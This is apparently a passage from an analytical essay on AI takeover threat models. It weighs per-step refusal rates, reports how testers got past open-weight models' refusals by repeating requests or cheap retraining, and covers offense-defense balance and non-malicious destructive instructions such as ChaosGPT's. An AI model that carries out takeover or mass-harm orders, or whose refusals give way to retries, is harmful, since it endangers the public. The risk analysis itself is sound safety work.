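An AI model could refuse the order. Taking over the world would require many actions, so even a small chance of refusal at each one adds up. If a plan included 50 recognisably harmful steps and the model independently refused each one 1 percent of the time, it would complete all of them 61 percent of the time. If it refused each one 10 percent of the time, it would complete all of them about once in 200 attempts.

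This protection is much weaker for open-weight models, because users can retry a refused step or retrain the model. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. Nielsen cites a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that a few hundred dollars of retraining made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's testers at CAISI, is less negative and calls the model's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

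Other people's AI systems could also stop the attacker. By the time a model was available to a billion users, the leading companies and governments would have better ones and far more computers to run them on. A model that could have overpowered humanity when it was first built might therefore lose that ability before the public got it. If that were true of every model, the public would never have access to an AI capable of takeover.

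A reader of Herd's essay also objected that if the first attacker can defeat everyone else, a responsible owner could use the same advantage earlier to prevent attacks, and if nobody has such an advantage, a later attacker should not be able to win either. The reply in the same discussion was that a preventive move might succeed but kill many people, so responsible owners could put it off until someone worse moved first.

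*AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* doubts that defenders could rely on having the stronger AI. A defensive system must obey the law, while an attacker's system can break into computers and pay people with stolen money. Defenders would have more money and the authorities' cooperation, but an attacker may need to win in only one field. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring attack and hacking as moderately favouring it, but calls these ratings speculative.

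Stronger defenders would therefore protect better against people who want power than against people who want everyone dead. Someone with an open-weight model who wanted to rule the world would have to defeat every stronger AI, and perhaps a thousand rivals with the same ambition, and keep defeating them. Someone who wanted everyone dead might need only one virus that spread faster than anyone could respond. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions will respond to this danger as they have to earlier ones, for example by screening DNA orders. He expects this to work in the short term but fears that AI will later produce dangerous technologies faster than institutions can adapt.

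### Orders given without malice

Perhaps only a small share of the instructions to destroy or conquer the world would be malicious. If one in 100,000 Auto-GPT users told it to destroy humanity, as ChaosGPT's creator did, the same rate among a billion users would produce 10,000 such instructions. That is 100 times the highest estimate of the number of omnicidal users. Most of the instructions would come from people who were joking, curious or testing the system's safeguards.

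Such instructions could also appear if far fewer people had access. At the same rate, 10,000 insiders would give an expected 0.1 such instructions, compared with at most 0.001 from omnicidal insiders. The true figure would probably be higher than 0.1, because some insiders' job is to test how a model responds to dangerous goals.

Sotos's formula covers these cases, because P includes every reason, intended or not, for which someone might end civilisation. They do not belong in a count of malicious principals, but they are sometimes hard to distinguish from cases that do. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* predicts that some owners will want their AI to take over because they think it would govern better than people do, or because they fear that an adversary's AI will take over first. These owners may mean well, but they count as malicious principals here because they are directing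 an AI towards illegitimate total power.

If the system warned users that it would really carry out the order and asked them to confirm it, most people who were joking would stop, but a user who wanted to kill everyone would not. Such safeguards could therefore prevent nearly all catastrophic instructions while barely reducing the danger from malice.
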